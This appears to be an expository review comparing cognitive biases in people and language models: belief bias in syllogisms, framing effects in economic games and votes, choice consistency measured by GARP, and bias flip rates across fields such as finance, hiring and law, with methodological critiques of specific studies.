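*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two people. A cautious one accepts 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, while a lenient one accepts 84% and 50%. They distinguish valid from invalid arguments about equally well ($d'$ is about 1 for both) and differ only in their thresholds for accepting an argument. But subtracting the acceptance rate for invalid arguments from the rate for valid ones makes the lenient person look like the better reasoner, by 34 points to 24.

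Dubé and his colleagues showed that a change in people's threshold for calling an argument valid can produce a pattern like Evans's without any believable content. Rotello and Heit (2014) report the figures in *The neural correlates of belief bias*. Two groups judged the same abstract syllogisms, half of them valid, but one group was told that 85% were valid and the other that 15% were. The first group accepted 79% of the valid arguments and 67% of the invalid ones, a difference of 12 points. The second accepted 55% and 31%, a difference of 24 points. The group that expected few valid arguments therefore appeared to reason twice as well, much as people had with unbelievable conclusions in Evans's study.

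In another of their experiments, people accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable, and 68% and 32% when they were unbelievable. The gaps in acceptance between valid and invalid arguments are 25 and 36 points, but the $d'$ values are much closer, at 0.80 and 0.94. People also rated their confidence, which let the researchers estimate how acceptance would change if people used stricter or looser thresholds. Across those thresholds, believability had no effect on how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones.

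Evans's own data fit this account less well. In the first experiment, $d'$ is 0 for believable conclusions and 1.3 for unbelievable ones. The corresponding values are 0.7 and 1.4 in the second experiment, and 0.9 and 1.6 in the third. If only the threshold shifted, the two values in each experiment would be equal. However, the calculation pools answers from different people, which can distort $d'$. The cautious and lenient people above each have a $d'$ of about 1, but pooling their answers gives 0.76.

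Trippas and colleagues avoided pooling by reanalyzing the individual answers of 993 people from 22 studies. On average, people distinguished valid from invalid arguments equally well whether or not the conclusions were believable, and the data favored no difference by about 7 to 1. But individuals differed. In one large study, 182 participants had also answered three trick questions, such as how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days (the answer is 100 days). Those who got at least one right did better on unbelievable conclusions, with a $d'$ of 1.38 against 0.91 on believable ones. The others scored about the same on both, 0.49 and 0.55. So the more analytic people may well have checked more carefully when they didn't believe the conclusion, as Evans and colleagues had suggested.

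Belief bias also depends on the type of task. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes experiments in which people chose the valid one of two arguments, so a general readiness to say "valid" couldn't affect the answer. Belief bias disappeared when people could see both arguments at once, but when they could see only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) nevertheless favored the threshold explanation in *Belief bias is response bias*, based on a more elaborate signal detection model.

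I find the evidence that believable conclusions make people readier to accept an argument much stronger than the evidence for a general change in reasoning. Some people in some tasks show both. Trippas and colleagues point out that lowering the threshold for accepting believable conclusions has exactly the same effect on answers as making every argument with such a conclusion feel stronger. The answers alone therefore can't show whether belief enters at the final decision or earlier. With a language model, researchers can also look inside the network for separate representations of validity and plausibility.

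### The first comparison of people and models

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) is the founding study of belief bias in language models. The version published in a journal in 2024 covers Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all far weaker than the models of late 2026. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems, so that the models could not have seen them in training, and gave the same problems to people.

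The study used three tasks. In the easiest, people and models completed a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". The second answer follows from the premise, though the first is true in the real world. Both people and models mostly answered correctly, and content had no significant effect on their accuracy. The second task was to judge whether syllogisms were valid. People and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed, mainly because they tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed. The third was Wason's card task. People and three of the models did clearly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, while the advantage was only marginally significant for the other two models.

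People and models also tended to get the same problems wrong, even among problems of the same type. In the first two tasks, models were less confident on problems that took people longer to answer.

The models also differed from people. They showed less matching bias on the card task, and Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 had a strong tendency to call nonsense syllogisms valid regardless of their form. This logical error can't be belief bias, since nobody has beliefs about nonsense words.

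The scoring method affected how often the models answered "valid". Lampinen and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers, after correcting for its general preference for each one. Without the correction, several models called every syllogism valid. The other models still showed content effects without it, so the correction did not create the main result. Because these models had learned mostly by predicting text, belief bias can arise without a mechanism specific to humans. It remains unclear whether the models copied people's mistakes or learned from the text that believable conclusions are usually true.

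### Fourteen newer models

In late 2025, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models released in 2024 and 2025. They made three variants of each of 40 syllogisms: one with nonsense words, one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. Each model judged all 160 syllogisms under four kinds of prompt and three settings for output randomness.

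Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias as accuracy when logic and belief agreed minus accuracy when they conflicted. This gap was positive for 12 of the 14 models and averaged 10.8 percentage points across all 14. It was below 2 points for GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6, which all answered at least 99% of the problems correctly. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, at 46.9 points.

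It would be easy to conclude that weak models believe what sounds plausible and strong ones follow logic. But the gap doesn't measure that very well. Write $H_B$ and $F_B$ for the shares of valid and invalid arguments that a reasoner accepts when the conclusion is believable, and $H_U$ and $F_U$ for the same shares when it is not. With equal numbers of each kind of problem, Rotello and Heit's algebra reduces the gap to

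$$\text{gap} = \frac{H_B+F_B}{2} - \frac{H_U+F_U}{2}$$

This measure is how much more often the reasoner answers "valid" when the conclusion is believable than when it is not. It captures belief bias as a readiness to accept believable conclusions, but it does not show whether belief makes the reasoning worse.

The imbalance between valid and invalid problems was more serious in the 14-model study. Poddar and colleagues grouped nonsense conclusions with unbelievable ones, so 64 of the 82 problems where logic and belief "agreed" were invalid, and 58 of the 78 where they "conflicted" were valid. A program that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second. This 52-point gap would look like belief bias, and it would be larger than that of any model in the study.

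The published accuracy figures make it possible to estimate how much of each gap comes from this imbalance. The last column below gives the gap for an imaginary model that accepts valid and invalid arguments at the same rates as the real one but pays no attention to believability:

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Published gap | Gap without any belief effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
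| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 2% | +46.9 | about +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 9% | +31.6 | about +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | under 1% | +28.0 | about +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87% | 9% | +12.5 | about +2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 0% | +1.4 | about +1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% | −13.7 | about −25 |

Llama 3.2 3B, the model with the worst score, labels most syllogisms "invalid". It gave the same answer to the ordinary and nonsense versions of a syllogism 92% of the time, so content probably didn't influence it strongly. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite provides better evidence of belief bias despite its much smaller gap, because its general tendency to reject arguments explains only about 2 of the 12.5 points. Believable conclusions probably also influenced Gemma 3 27B, even though its gap is in the opposite direction, because it accepts so many arguments that the gap should be even further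 below zero. These estimates are rough because they combine all the prompts and settings, but they change the ranking considerably.

Poddar and colleagues' conclusion that the best models struggle to judge plausibility has a similar flaw. These models' answers matched the believability labels only about 52% of the time, but the prompts asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises. A model that answered every problem correctly would match those labels on 82 of the 160 problems, or 51%.

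### Whether more capable models are free of the bias

The four best models judged short syllogisms almost perfectly, whatever the syllogisms were about. Size alone doesn't explain this, since GPT-OSS-20B did far better than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Poddar and colleagues credit architecture and training, although they compared finished models that differ in many ways at once.

Across the 14 models, the more accurate ones tended to have smaller gaps. Part of that relationship is unavoidable, because a model that gets 99% of these problems right makes fewer than two mistakes in 160. Even if all of them fell on the problems where logic and belief conflict, its gap would be only about 2 points. On problems this easy, a capable model therefore shows little visible effect, and its scores can't show whether believable conclusions have stopped influencing it or the logic is clear enough to outweigh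 them. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of these four, so another test with short syllogisms would probably reveal little about them. Near-perfect scores in SemEval-2026 Task 11, the syllogism competition, would also leave both explanations possible.

Research on people suggests that difficulty matters. Trippas, Handley and Verde found in *The SDT model of belief bias* that believability affected how accurately people judged complex syllogisms but not simple ones. But the human evidence covers a narrow range. There are 512 possible syllogisms, and 21 of the 22 studies that Trippas and colleagues reanalyzed drew on the same 16 forms. In nearly all this work, people also judge a conclusion they are given rather than draw their own. The forms that are hard to judge are not always the ones that are hard to draw a conclusion from, so a model that judges well might still draw believable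 conclusions that don't follow.

Longer arguments give a model more chances to rely on belief instead of logic. It might accept a plausible intermediate step without checking it, or supply a missing premise because it is true. Real arguments also tend to be better or worse rather than valid or invalid, and belief may affect judgments of them differently. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) found that people told good arguments from bad ones better when they held stronger beliefs about them. To test a strong model, researchers would need arguments hard enough to produce a fair number of mistakes, with equal numbers of valid and invalid ones in each of the believable, unbelievable and nonsense versions.

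## How the story around a choice changes the choice

Choices are harder to grade than syllogisms. A syllogism is either valid or invalid, so a reasoner whose verdict changes with the believability of the conclusion has made a mistake. How much of $1,000 someone should give to a stranger depends on what the giver wants, and a different story may change what the giver wants without any error in reasoning. The same difficulty appears in experiments on people where only a name changes.

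In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play this game for money. They called it the "Community Game" to half the students and the "Wall Street Game" to the other half. O'Brien (2013) reports in The Atlantic's *These 2 Words Will Make You More Selfish* that 67% cooperated in the Community Game and 33% in the Wall Street Game.

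The players' reputations mattered much less. Coconote's *Pre-Read Week 6* (2025), a set of study notes on the paper, describes 48 men who played seven rounds after their dormitory advisers predicted who would cooperate. The predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors. With so few players, the size of the gap is uncertain. But the name also affected trainee pilots in the Israeli air force, whose instructors predicted no better. People who only heard about the game underestimated how much its name would matter.

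A name might change what players want, or what they expect the other player to do. Many people cooperate if they think the other person will, and *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* notes that labels seem to change this expectation as well as the choice. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), an experiment with a related game, people contributed more when it was called the Wall Street game. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for players' expectations, so the name's effect may depend on what players think it means to everyone else.

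The dictator game offers another test. One person divides a sum and the other has no say, so the divider has no response to predict. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) used the game for this reason in *Do People Care about Social Context?* *Who cooperates in repeated games* summarizes their later published result, which was that framing influenced giving in the dictator game less than it influenced choices in the prisoner's dilemma. That favors expectations as the explanation, but *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed effects of framing and finds that both preferences and expectations predicted how much people contributed to a group.

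A player who cares only about money should defect in a single round, whichever name the game is given. But over seven rounds, even a selfish player can earn more by cooperating early if they expect the other player to cooperate in return. A player who cooperates more in the Community Game may therefore be making a sensible guess that their partner, who has heard the same name, is more likely to cooperate too.

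### Testing whether choices fit together

Economists have a way to test whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing what that person wants. Suppose a shopper spends $12 a week on meat and vegetables:

| Week | Meat, per kg | Vegetables, per kg | Basket bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 5 kg meat, 2 kg vegetables | $9 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 kg meat, 5 kg vegetables | $9 |

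In week 1 the shopper could have bought the vegetable-heavy basket and kept $3, so buying the meat-heavy one reveals a preference for it. In week 2 the shopper reveals the opposite preference. No fixed tastes can explain both purchases if the shopper always prefers more food to less.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions like this one. It also covers longer chains. If someone reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C, they violate GARP by buying C when A would have cost less. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat shows that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them.

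The usual index of consistency measures how serious the violations are. If $q^t$ is the basket bought at prices $p^t$, the index is the largest $e$ between 0 and 1 for which some utility function $U$ satisfies

$$U(q^t)\ge U(q)\quad\text{whenever}\quad p^t\cdot q\le e\,p^t\cdot q^t$$

At $e=1$, each basket must be at least as good as everything the shopper could have afforded. At a lower $e$, it must only be at least as good as everything that cost up to that fraction of the budget. The shopper above scores 0.75, because the contradiction disappears if each $12 budget counts as only $9. The index measures only how consistent the choices are, so a miser and a philanthropist can both score 1.

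If this index measured a general ability to choose well, people who are consistent in one setting should be consistent in others. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. The researchers used two years of records to calculate how consistently each customer bought meat and vegetables. The same customers then took part in an experiment, making 22 choices about how to divide tokens between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, and both were equally likely to be chosen. The average scores were almost the same, 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment, but a customer's score in one did not predict their score in the other. Three other indices of consistency gave the same result.

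In a second experiment, 302 other customers made choices in three tasks, one about risk, one about sharing money with another person, and one about food. People who were consistent in one task tended to be consistent in the others, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.41. Consistency seems to carry over better between similar-looking experimental tasks than from an experiment to shopping.

Noise is probably part of the reason no link appeared between people's scores in the experiment and in the supermarket. Shoppers' scores in one two-year period barely predicted their scores in another, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. When Chen and colleagues compared each person's choices with random reshufflings of them, they could distinguish 77% of people from random choosers in the experiment, but only 23% in the supermarket. A family that buys more meat for a holiday can also look inconsistent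 without being so. A measure this unstable could hide a modest link, though a strong one should still have been visible.

A language model once appeared more rational than people on the same index. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), a partly overlapping team, had GPT-3.5-Turbo divide 100 points between two goods at varying prices. The goods were risky assets, payments now and later, payments to oneself and another person, or meat and tomatoes. The model's average scores ranged from 0.997 to 0.999, while Americans given the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

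The model's average scores fell to between 0.70 and 0.90 when the prices stated how many points one unit cost instead of how many units one point would buy, even though the budgets stayed the same. When the model had to pick from 11 ready-made options, its scores fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. People's scores fell too, but by less.

GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations out of date, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. The drop in them is still a useful example because it is harder to justify than the effect of a game's name. The reworded prices gave no hint about anyone's intentions. The model's choices under the new wording also contradicted each other, so the wording did more than change its preferences.

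### One game told in forty ways

GARP tests whether a model's choices in one setting are consistent with each other. In June 2026, Dong and colleagues used seven standard games and decision problems to measure portability, which is whether a model's choices in one scenario predict what it will do in another. Their main models were GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), all released in 2024 or 2025 and far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

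Two of the seven tasks, the dictator game and the ultimatum game, have already come up. The other five are:

- **Trust game:** the player sends money to a partner. The amount grows two to four times on the way, and the partner may send some back.
- **Public goods game:** four people contribute to a pool, which grows by a stated factor before they share it equally.
- **Beauty contest:** each player names a number, and the one closest to a given multiple of the average wins.
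- **Lottery choice:** the player picks one of two gambles.
- **Two-by-two game:** two players each choose A or B, and a table shows what each would earn.

The experiment then went as follows for each game and model:

1. The researchers prepared 40 stories, most of them written by ChatGPT. In one dictator story, for example, the money is a surprise bonus, and in another it is left over from a research project.
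2. They varied the sums and probabilities at random and collected many decisions from the model for each story.
3. They pooled the decisions from some of the stories and fitted a linear formula that predicts the model's choice from the numbers alone.
4. They took a story that they had left out and fitted a second formula to 70% of the decisions made in it.
5. Both formulas then predicted the remaining 30% of the decisions in that story.

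If the story makes no difference, the borrowed formula from step 3 and the home formula from step 4 should give nearly the same predictions. To compare them, Dong and colleagues sorted the predictions into up to 20 bins and paired each with the choice the model actually made. This gives two distributions, $P$ for the borrowed formula and $Q$ for the home formula. The total variation distance between them is

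$$TV(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_{a,b}\left|P(a,b)-Q(a,b)\right|$$

where $a$ is the model's choice and $b$ is the bin that contains the prediction. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. They repeated the comparison with many random selections of stories.

### What a distance of 0.35 means

Averaged over the four main models and all seven games, the distance was 0.349. This measures how much the two formulas' predictions differ for the same choices, so it does not mean that the story changed 35% of the choices.

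The distance limits how far wrong an evaluator could go by relying on the borrowed formula. Suppose the evaluator scores each prediction from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the choice. If the home formula averages 0.80 and the distance is 0.35, the borrowed formula must average at least 0.45. Some scoring rule would produce the full difference of 0.35, but most would produce a smaller one.

The distance can also be large when the predictions are nearly the same. In a dictator game with between $250 and $2,000 to divide, the range in the experiment, the borrowed formula might predict that the model will give away 30% of the money and the home formula 31%. With 20 bins, that one-point difference moves about 40% of the predictions into a neighboring bin. If nearly every test decision involves a different amount of money, each of those moves adds its full share to the distance, which is then about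 0.4.

When the only possible answers are A and B, many decisions share the same answer, and moves in and out of a bin largely cancel out. The distance should therefore tend to be larger in games with more possible answers, and the results follow this pattern closely:

| Game | Possible answers | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | 2 | 0.052 |
| Two-by-two game | 2 | about 0.20 |
| Beauty contest | 11 to 51 | about 0.20 |
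| Public goods game | hundreds or more | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum game | 50,000 or more | 0.480 |
| Dictator game | hundreds or more | 0.525 |
| Trust game | 1,000 or more | 0.525 |

Dong and colleagues point out that choices carry over least from one story to another in games that invite thoughts of fairness, cooperation and reciprocity. Those thoughts may explain the difference, but players in these games also name a sum of money, and the table doesn't show which explanation is right. The most informative comparison is between the lottery and the two-by-two game, because both offer two possible answers. The story mattered more in the two-by-two game, which involves another player.

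Their other measures suggest a smaller effect. The borrowed formula's typical error was about 3% larger than the home formula's when the models answered directly, and about 1% larger when they reasoned first. Adding the story's identity to a formula based on the numbers explained another 7.6% of the variation in direct answers, and 3.4% with reasoning. More flexible formulas produced larger distances, up to an average of 0.611. They may capture more of the story's influence, but they also vary more from sample to sample, so two of them would differ more even if the story had no effect.

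Overall, the experiment shows that these models' choices depended on the story. It doesn't show that a third of their behavior did.

Comparisons within one game are safer because the possible answers stay the same. Asking the models for a chain of thought reduced the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326, but the effect varied by game. The distance fell by 80% in the two-by-two game and rose by 21% in the ultimatum game, where it rose by 74% for GPT-4.1-nano.

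The written reasoning suggests why. In the two-by-two game, 84% of it discussed strategy, which depends on the table of payoffs. In the ultimatum game, 89% of it mentioned fairness, and what seems fair can easily depend on where the money came from.

Dong and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, on three of the games. Its distances were low, at 0.049 for both the lottery and the two-by-two game and 0.129 for the beauty contest. But with chain of thought, Gemma did better than DeepSeek-R1 on the lottery, and GPT-4.1-nano did better on the two-by-two game. DeepSeek-R1 did not play any of the four games with large sums to divide, so its results don't show whether reasoning models are more stable where fairness matters.

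### A vote that changes with its wording

A much larger difference appeared when Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a life-or-death vote. Every living person chooses A or B, with these consequences:

| Your choice | Fewer than half choose B | More than half choose B |
|---|---|---|
| A | You live | You live |
| B | You die | You live |

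In one version, which Wang and Zhang call the instrumental framing, choosing A guarantees survival, and choosing B means death if fewer than half choose it. In the other, the cooperative framing, those who chose B die if more than half choose A, but everyone survives if more than half choose B. Each model answered each version 20 times with a single letter. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the instrumental framing and 68.8% with the cooperative one.

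The change was widespread but uneven. The three Mistral models never chose B under the instrumental wording and always chose it under the cooperative one. The 14 Claude models gave no valid answer in more than a quarter of the trials, but their valid answers switched completely from A to B. The three DeepSeek models' rate of choosing B rose only from 25% to 35%. The randomness setting was very low, so the 20 repetitions add little, and the evidence is closer to 82 observations per version than to 1,640. The totals also pool large and small models of different generations, so they may not describe the strongest ones.

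The two versions are almost equivalent. The cooperative wording doesn't cover an exact tie, but that hardly matters in a vote of all humanity. More importantly, the instrumental wording states that A is safe, while readers of the cooperative wording have to work that out themselves. A model that must answer with one letter, without reasoning, may miss it.

B is also not clearly the prosocial choice, because nobody would die if everyone chose A. Choosing B never improves your chances of survival, and it helps others only if they have chosen B too and your vote gives them a majority. The sensible choice for someone who cares about other people therefore depends on how many of them are likely to choose B.

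The wording can change expectations about what others will choose, as the name of a game does for people. A reader who assumes that everyone sees the cooperative wording might expect most of them to choose B. That would have been correct among these models, since B received 77% of the valid votes under the cooperative wording and 5% under the instrumental one. The change from A to B could then be a reasonable attempt to vote with the majority or a failure to notice that A is always safe. Telling the models what share of the others will choose B, and spelling out all four outcomes, would help separate these explanations.

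### Questions about preferences and questions about beliefs

The story may matter most when no calculation settles the answer. A January 2026 paper by Bini and colleagues gives some support for this. They asked 12 models, from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation and the one before it, 16 classic psychology questions. Six were about preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble, and ten were about beliefs, such as how likely something is given the evidence. The team classified each answer as rational, human-like (the typical human error), or neither.

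Newer and larger models gave more rational answers about beliefs but more human-like ones about preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on all ten. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus did so on four. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may push models toward human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find statistically correct answers. They did not test either explanation.

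Probability theory determines the answers to the belief questions but not to most of the preference questions. For preferences, the standard for a rational answer was sometimes stricter than expected utility requires, as with the 1979 pair of gambles, so a more human-like answer isn't always worse. The questions are also famous, so a larger model may have learned both the correct answers about beliefs and the usual human answers about preferences from its training text.

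A less familiar forecasting task showed how fragile the rational beliefs were. The models saw a chart of a random series in which each value keeps some fraction of the previous one, and had to predict its future values. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted the next value well, but five steps ahead they expected recent values to persist for too long, a common human error. They made the same error about the next value when the prompt included the formula behind the series, although the formula should have made the task easier.

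Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by only 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs. Bini and colleagues then tried longer instructions on three of the preference questions. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not reduce the biases. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning not to make the same mistakes, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points. Bini and colleagues blame information overload, but describing the usual human choices may also have made the models more likely to repeat them.

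### When a different answer is reasonable

A model isn't necessarily irrational if its choices change with the story, because sometimes the story changes the problem as well. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. In one scenario, a coach with two minutes left in a championship game can choose between a certain half-point improvement, a 50% chance of one point, and a 25% chance of two. When the game was tied, the models took the certain half point 89% of the time. When the team was 15 points behind, they took the riskiest option 86% of the time.

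Payne treats this as a framing effect because all three options are worth half a point on average. But a coach wants to win rather than maximize average points. In a tied game, a certain lead may be enough for the title, while the riskiest option fails three times out of four. A team 15 points behind has little reason to play safe. The score affects the payoff, so it belongs in $x$, the part of the problem that should influence the choice. The models' answers therefore look sensible.

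Some of the stories in the portability experiment raise a similar problem. In one version of the ultimatum game, the money is a publisher's advance for a co-authored book, and the other player is the collaborator. In another, it is a research grant. A co-author has an obvious claim to half of the advance, but it is less clear how the players should split the grant. People might also keep more of a bonus they had earned than of money left over from a project. The norm of fairness that applies depends on the story, so someone who cares about fairness should take the story into account.

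In the trust game, the story can also change how much money the player should expect, even when the rules and the multiplier stay the same. Sending money pays off only if the partner returns enough of it, and a story about the partner's plans may make that more or less likely.

Dong and colleagues argue that a model must behave the same way in every story only when the evaluator's payoffs depend on nothing but $x$, so they do not treat every change of behavior as irrational. A bank that wants its loans to depend on finances alone can count any effect of an applicant's life story as a failure. But a couple who ask a model to divide their belongings fairly probably want it to consider who paid for what and who needs each item more.

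Portability also doesn't show that a model chooses well. A model that keeps all the money in every dictator game is portable, but few people would want it to decide how to share money.

Other kinds of instability are much harder to defend. The lottery task involves nobody else's expectations or claims, so an evaluator who cares only about the money has no reason to accept a choice that changes with the story. Other people's expectations or claims don't justify GPT-3.5-Turbo's response to reworded prices either. When the main models answered directly in the two-by-two game, between 15% and 36% of their choices were not part of any equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by switching alone). The story might affect what the other player is likely to do, but these choices look more like a failure to work through the table than sensitivity to a norm.

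An experimenter can make the social games easier to judge by stating what the model might otherwise infer from the game's name. The prompt could tell the model to maximize its own expected earnings and state how the other player will respond to each choice. If the model still cooperated more in a single round of the Community Game than in one of the Wall Street Game, it would be making a mistake, given that goal.

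## How bias differs between finance, medicine, law and other fields

Moving a problem from medicine to finance changes the people and objects in it, as any change of scenario does, but it usually also changes the kind of question, the evidence and the number of defensible answers. If a model resists a misleading detail in one field but not in another, its resistance may carry over poorly, or the second problem may have been harder or had more defensible answers. This ambiguity affects the broadest comparison of fields.

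Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 models in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. They wrote pairs of short cases in ten fields and changed one supposedly irrelevant detail in each pair. The detail was a person's name or race (demographic), the prestige of a source (authority), or the wording of a fact (framing). Ten fields and three kinds of detail make 30 areas. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model's verdict changed:

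$$FR=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i,z_i)\neq f(x_i,z_i')\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model's verdict, $x_i$ holds the relevant facts of case $i$, and $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the two versions of the detail. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the verdicts differ and 0 when they match. These are the rates for all the models together:

| Field | Authority | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 22.6% | 20.4% |
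| Hiring | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Content moderation | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Insurance | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Healthcare | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Lending | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Criminal justice | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Legal | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Education | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Customer service | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Average | 5.8% | 5.0% |

Demographic details mattered less, with an average of 2.2% and no field above 4.7%.

About 5% of verdicts flipped even when Basu and Chakraborty changed only punctuation or swapped in a synonym. Only three of the 30 combinations of bias and field have a 95% confidence interval entirely above that rate: authority and framing in finance, and authority in hiring. Without finance, the average flip rates drop to 3.9% for authority and 3.3% for framing. The study is therefore good evidence that finance stands out, but it gives little basis for ranking the other fields.

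It also can't show whether a particular model's resistance to bias carries over from one area to another. Each model judged only ten pairs per area, so one flip moves its rate for that area by ten percentage points.

### Why finance might stand out

In one of the finance cases, a company has $285 million in revenue, 28% growth and a share price 42 times its earnings. Either JP Morgan's top analyst or a retail investor's blog rates it a strong buy, and the model must recommend buying, holding or selling. Basu and Chakraborty describe a model that switched from "buy" to "hold" when the rating came from the blog. The company's figures are the same in both versions, but the rating is also evidence, and how much it should count depends on who gave it. Some of the 22.6% may therefore be sensible, though this doesn't explain the 20.4% for framing.

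The decision is also close. By contrast, a criminal justice case concerns a first-time offender with a steady job who had two grams of marijuana, and the options are a diversion program, probation and prison. Diversion is such an obvious choice that a change of name could influence the model without changing its verdict. Suppose a model answers yes whenever its inclination toward yes is above 50%, and an irrelevant detail lowers that inclination by 10 points. The detail changes the answer if the model starts at 55%, but not if it starts at 95%.

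Basu and Chakraborty suggest that developers have trained models with particular care in fields such as criminal justice and education. Two of their other results make me doubt this. They built more criminal cases from real records in COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. GPT-5.2 had a flip rate of 14% for authority and 16% for framing on these cases, far above the rates in the table. The table's rates combine all 11 models, and the new test had only 50 pairs of each kind, so the difference is uncertain. Still, flip rates may vary about as much between sets of cases within one field as they do between fields.

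In the other test, models only extracted facts from each case, and a fixed scoring rule made the decision. In education, where almost no decisions had flipped before, authority now flipped 12.2% and framing 16.3%. It seems likely that the models were always somewhat sensitive to these details, and that the scoring rule's cutoffs turned small differences into different decisions. If the models had been trained to ignore such details in education, they should have ignored them here too.

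### A bias that follows the model

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, found almost the opposite pattern in July 2026. They gave 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 3.1, 60 scenarios about whether somebody's plan would work out. Ten scenarios came from each of six domains: academic life, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and work projects. Each model estimated the probability of success, $s^+$, and separately the probability of failure, $s^-$, from 0 to 100. The bias score is

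$$\text{Skew}=s^+-(100-s^-)$$

For example, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing it, for a score of 72 − 80 = −8. GPT-5.4's average over all the scenarios was +10. Fourteen models had positive averages, between +4.2 and +16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −7.7.

Model identity explained 35.3% of the variance in these scores, the individual scenario 24.2% and the domain only 3.7%. In a similar analysis in the appendix, the domain explained 1.4%. Among the six models for which Cho and Koshiyama give results by domain, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest score in every domain, tied once with GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always had the lowest. Only Claude Haiku 4.5's score changed sign, at −0.7 in academic life and between +6.5 and +8.3 elsewhere. For this bias, a model's score in one domain is a fairly good guide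 to its score in another.

The score, however, equals $s^++s^--100$, the amount by which the two probabilities add up to more than 100, so it doesn't really measure optimism. A model that always put success at 95% and failure at 5% would be very optimistic but would score zero. A positive score means that the model tends to overrate whichever outcome the question names. This looks like a general habit of answering, similar to a tendency to call arguments valid, so it is not surprising that it changes little with the subject.

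The choice of scenarios may also have made the domain look less important. Cho and Koshiyama replaced scenarios on which the models hardly disagreed, and this replacement favors differences between models. They also reviewed scenarios in which the two probabilities were off by more than 20 points on average, and this review could have removed some of the most biased ones.

### How both results can be right

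Bias rates can differ noticeably between fields even when the field explains little of the variance. Even in finance, more than three quarters of the verdicts stayed the same when the source changed. Based on the published rates, the field explains only about 7% of the variance in whether an individual verdict flips because of authority, and about 6% for framing. So Cho and Koshiyama's 3.7% is closer to Basu and Chakraborty's result than it first appears.

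The studies differ on how much the model matters relative to the field. In Basu and Chakraborty's data, the model explains only 1% or 2% of the variance in flips, less than the field does. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the studies test different types of bias. A model can overrate the outcome named in a question in any field, but how much weight a source deserves depends on the subject. The measures also matter, because a score from 0 to 100 records small shifts, while a verdict changes after a small shift only if the case is close.

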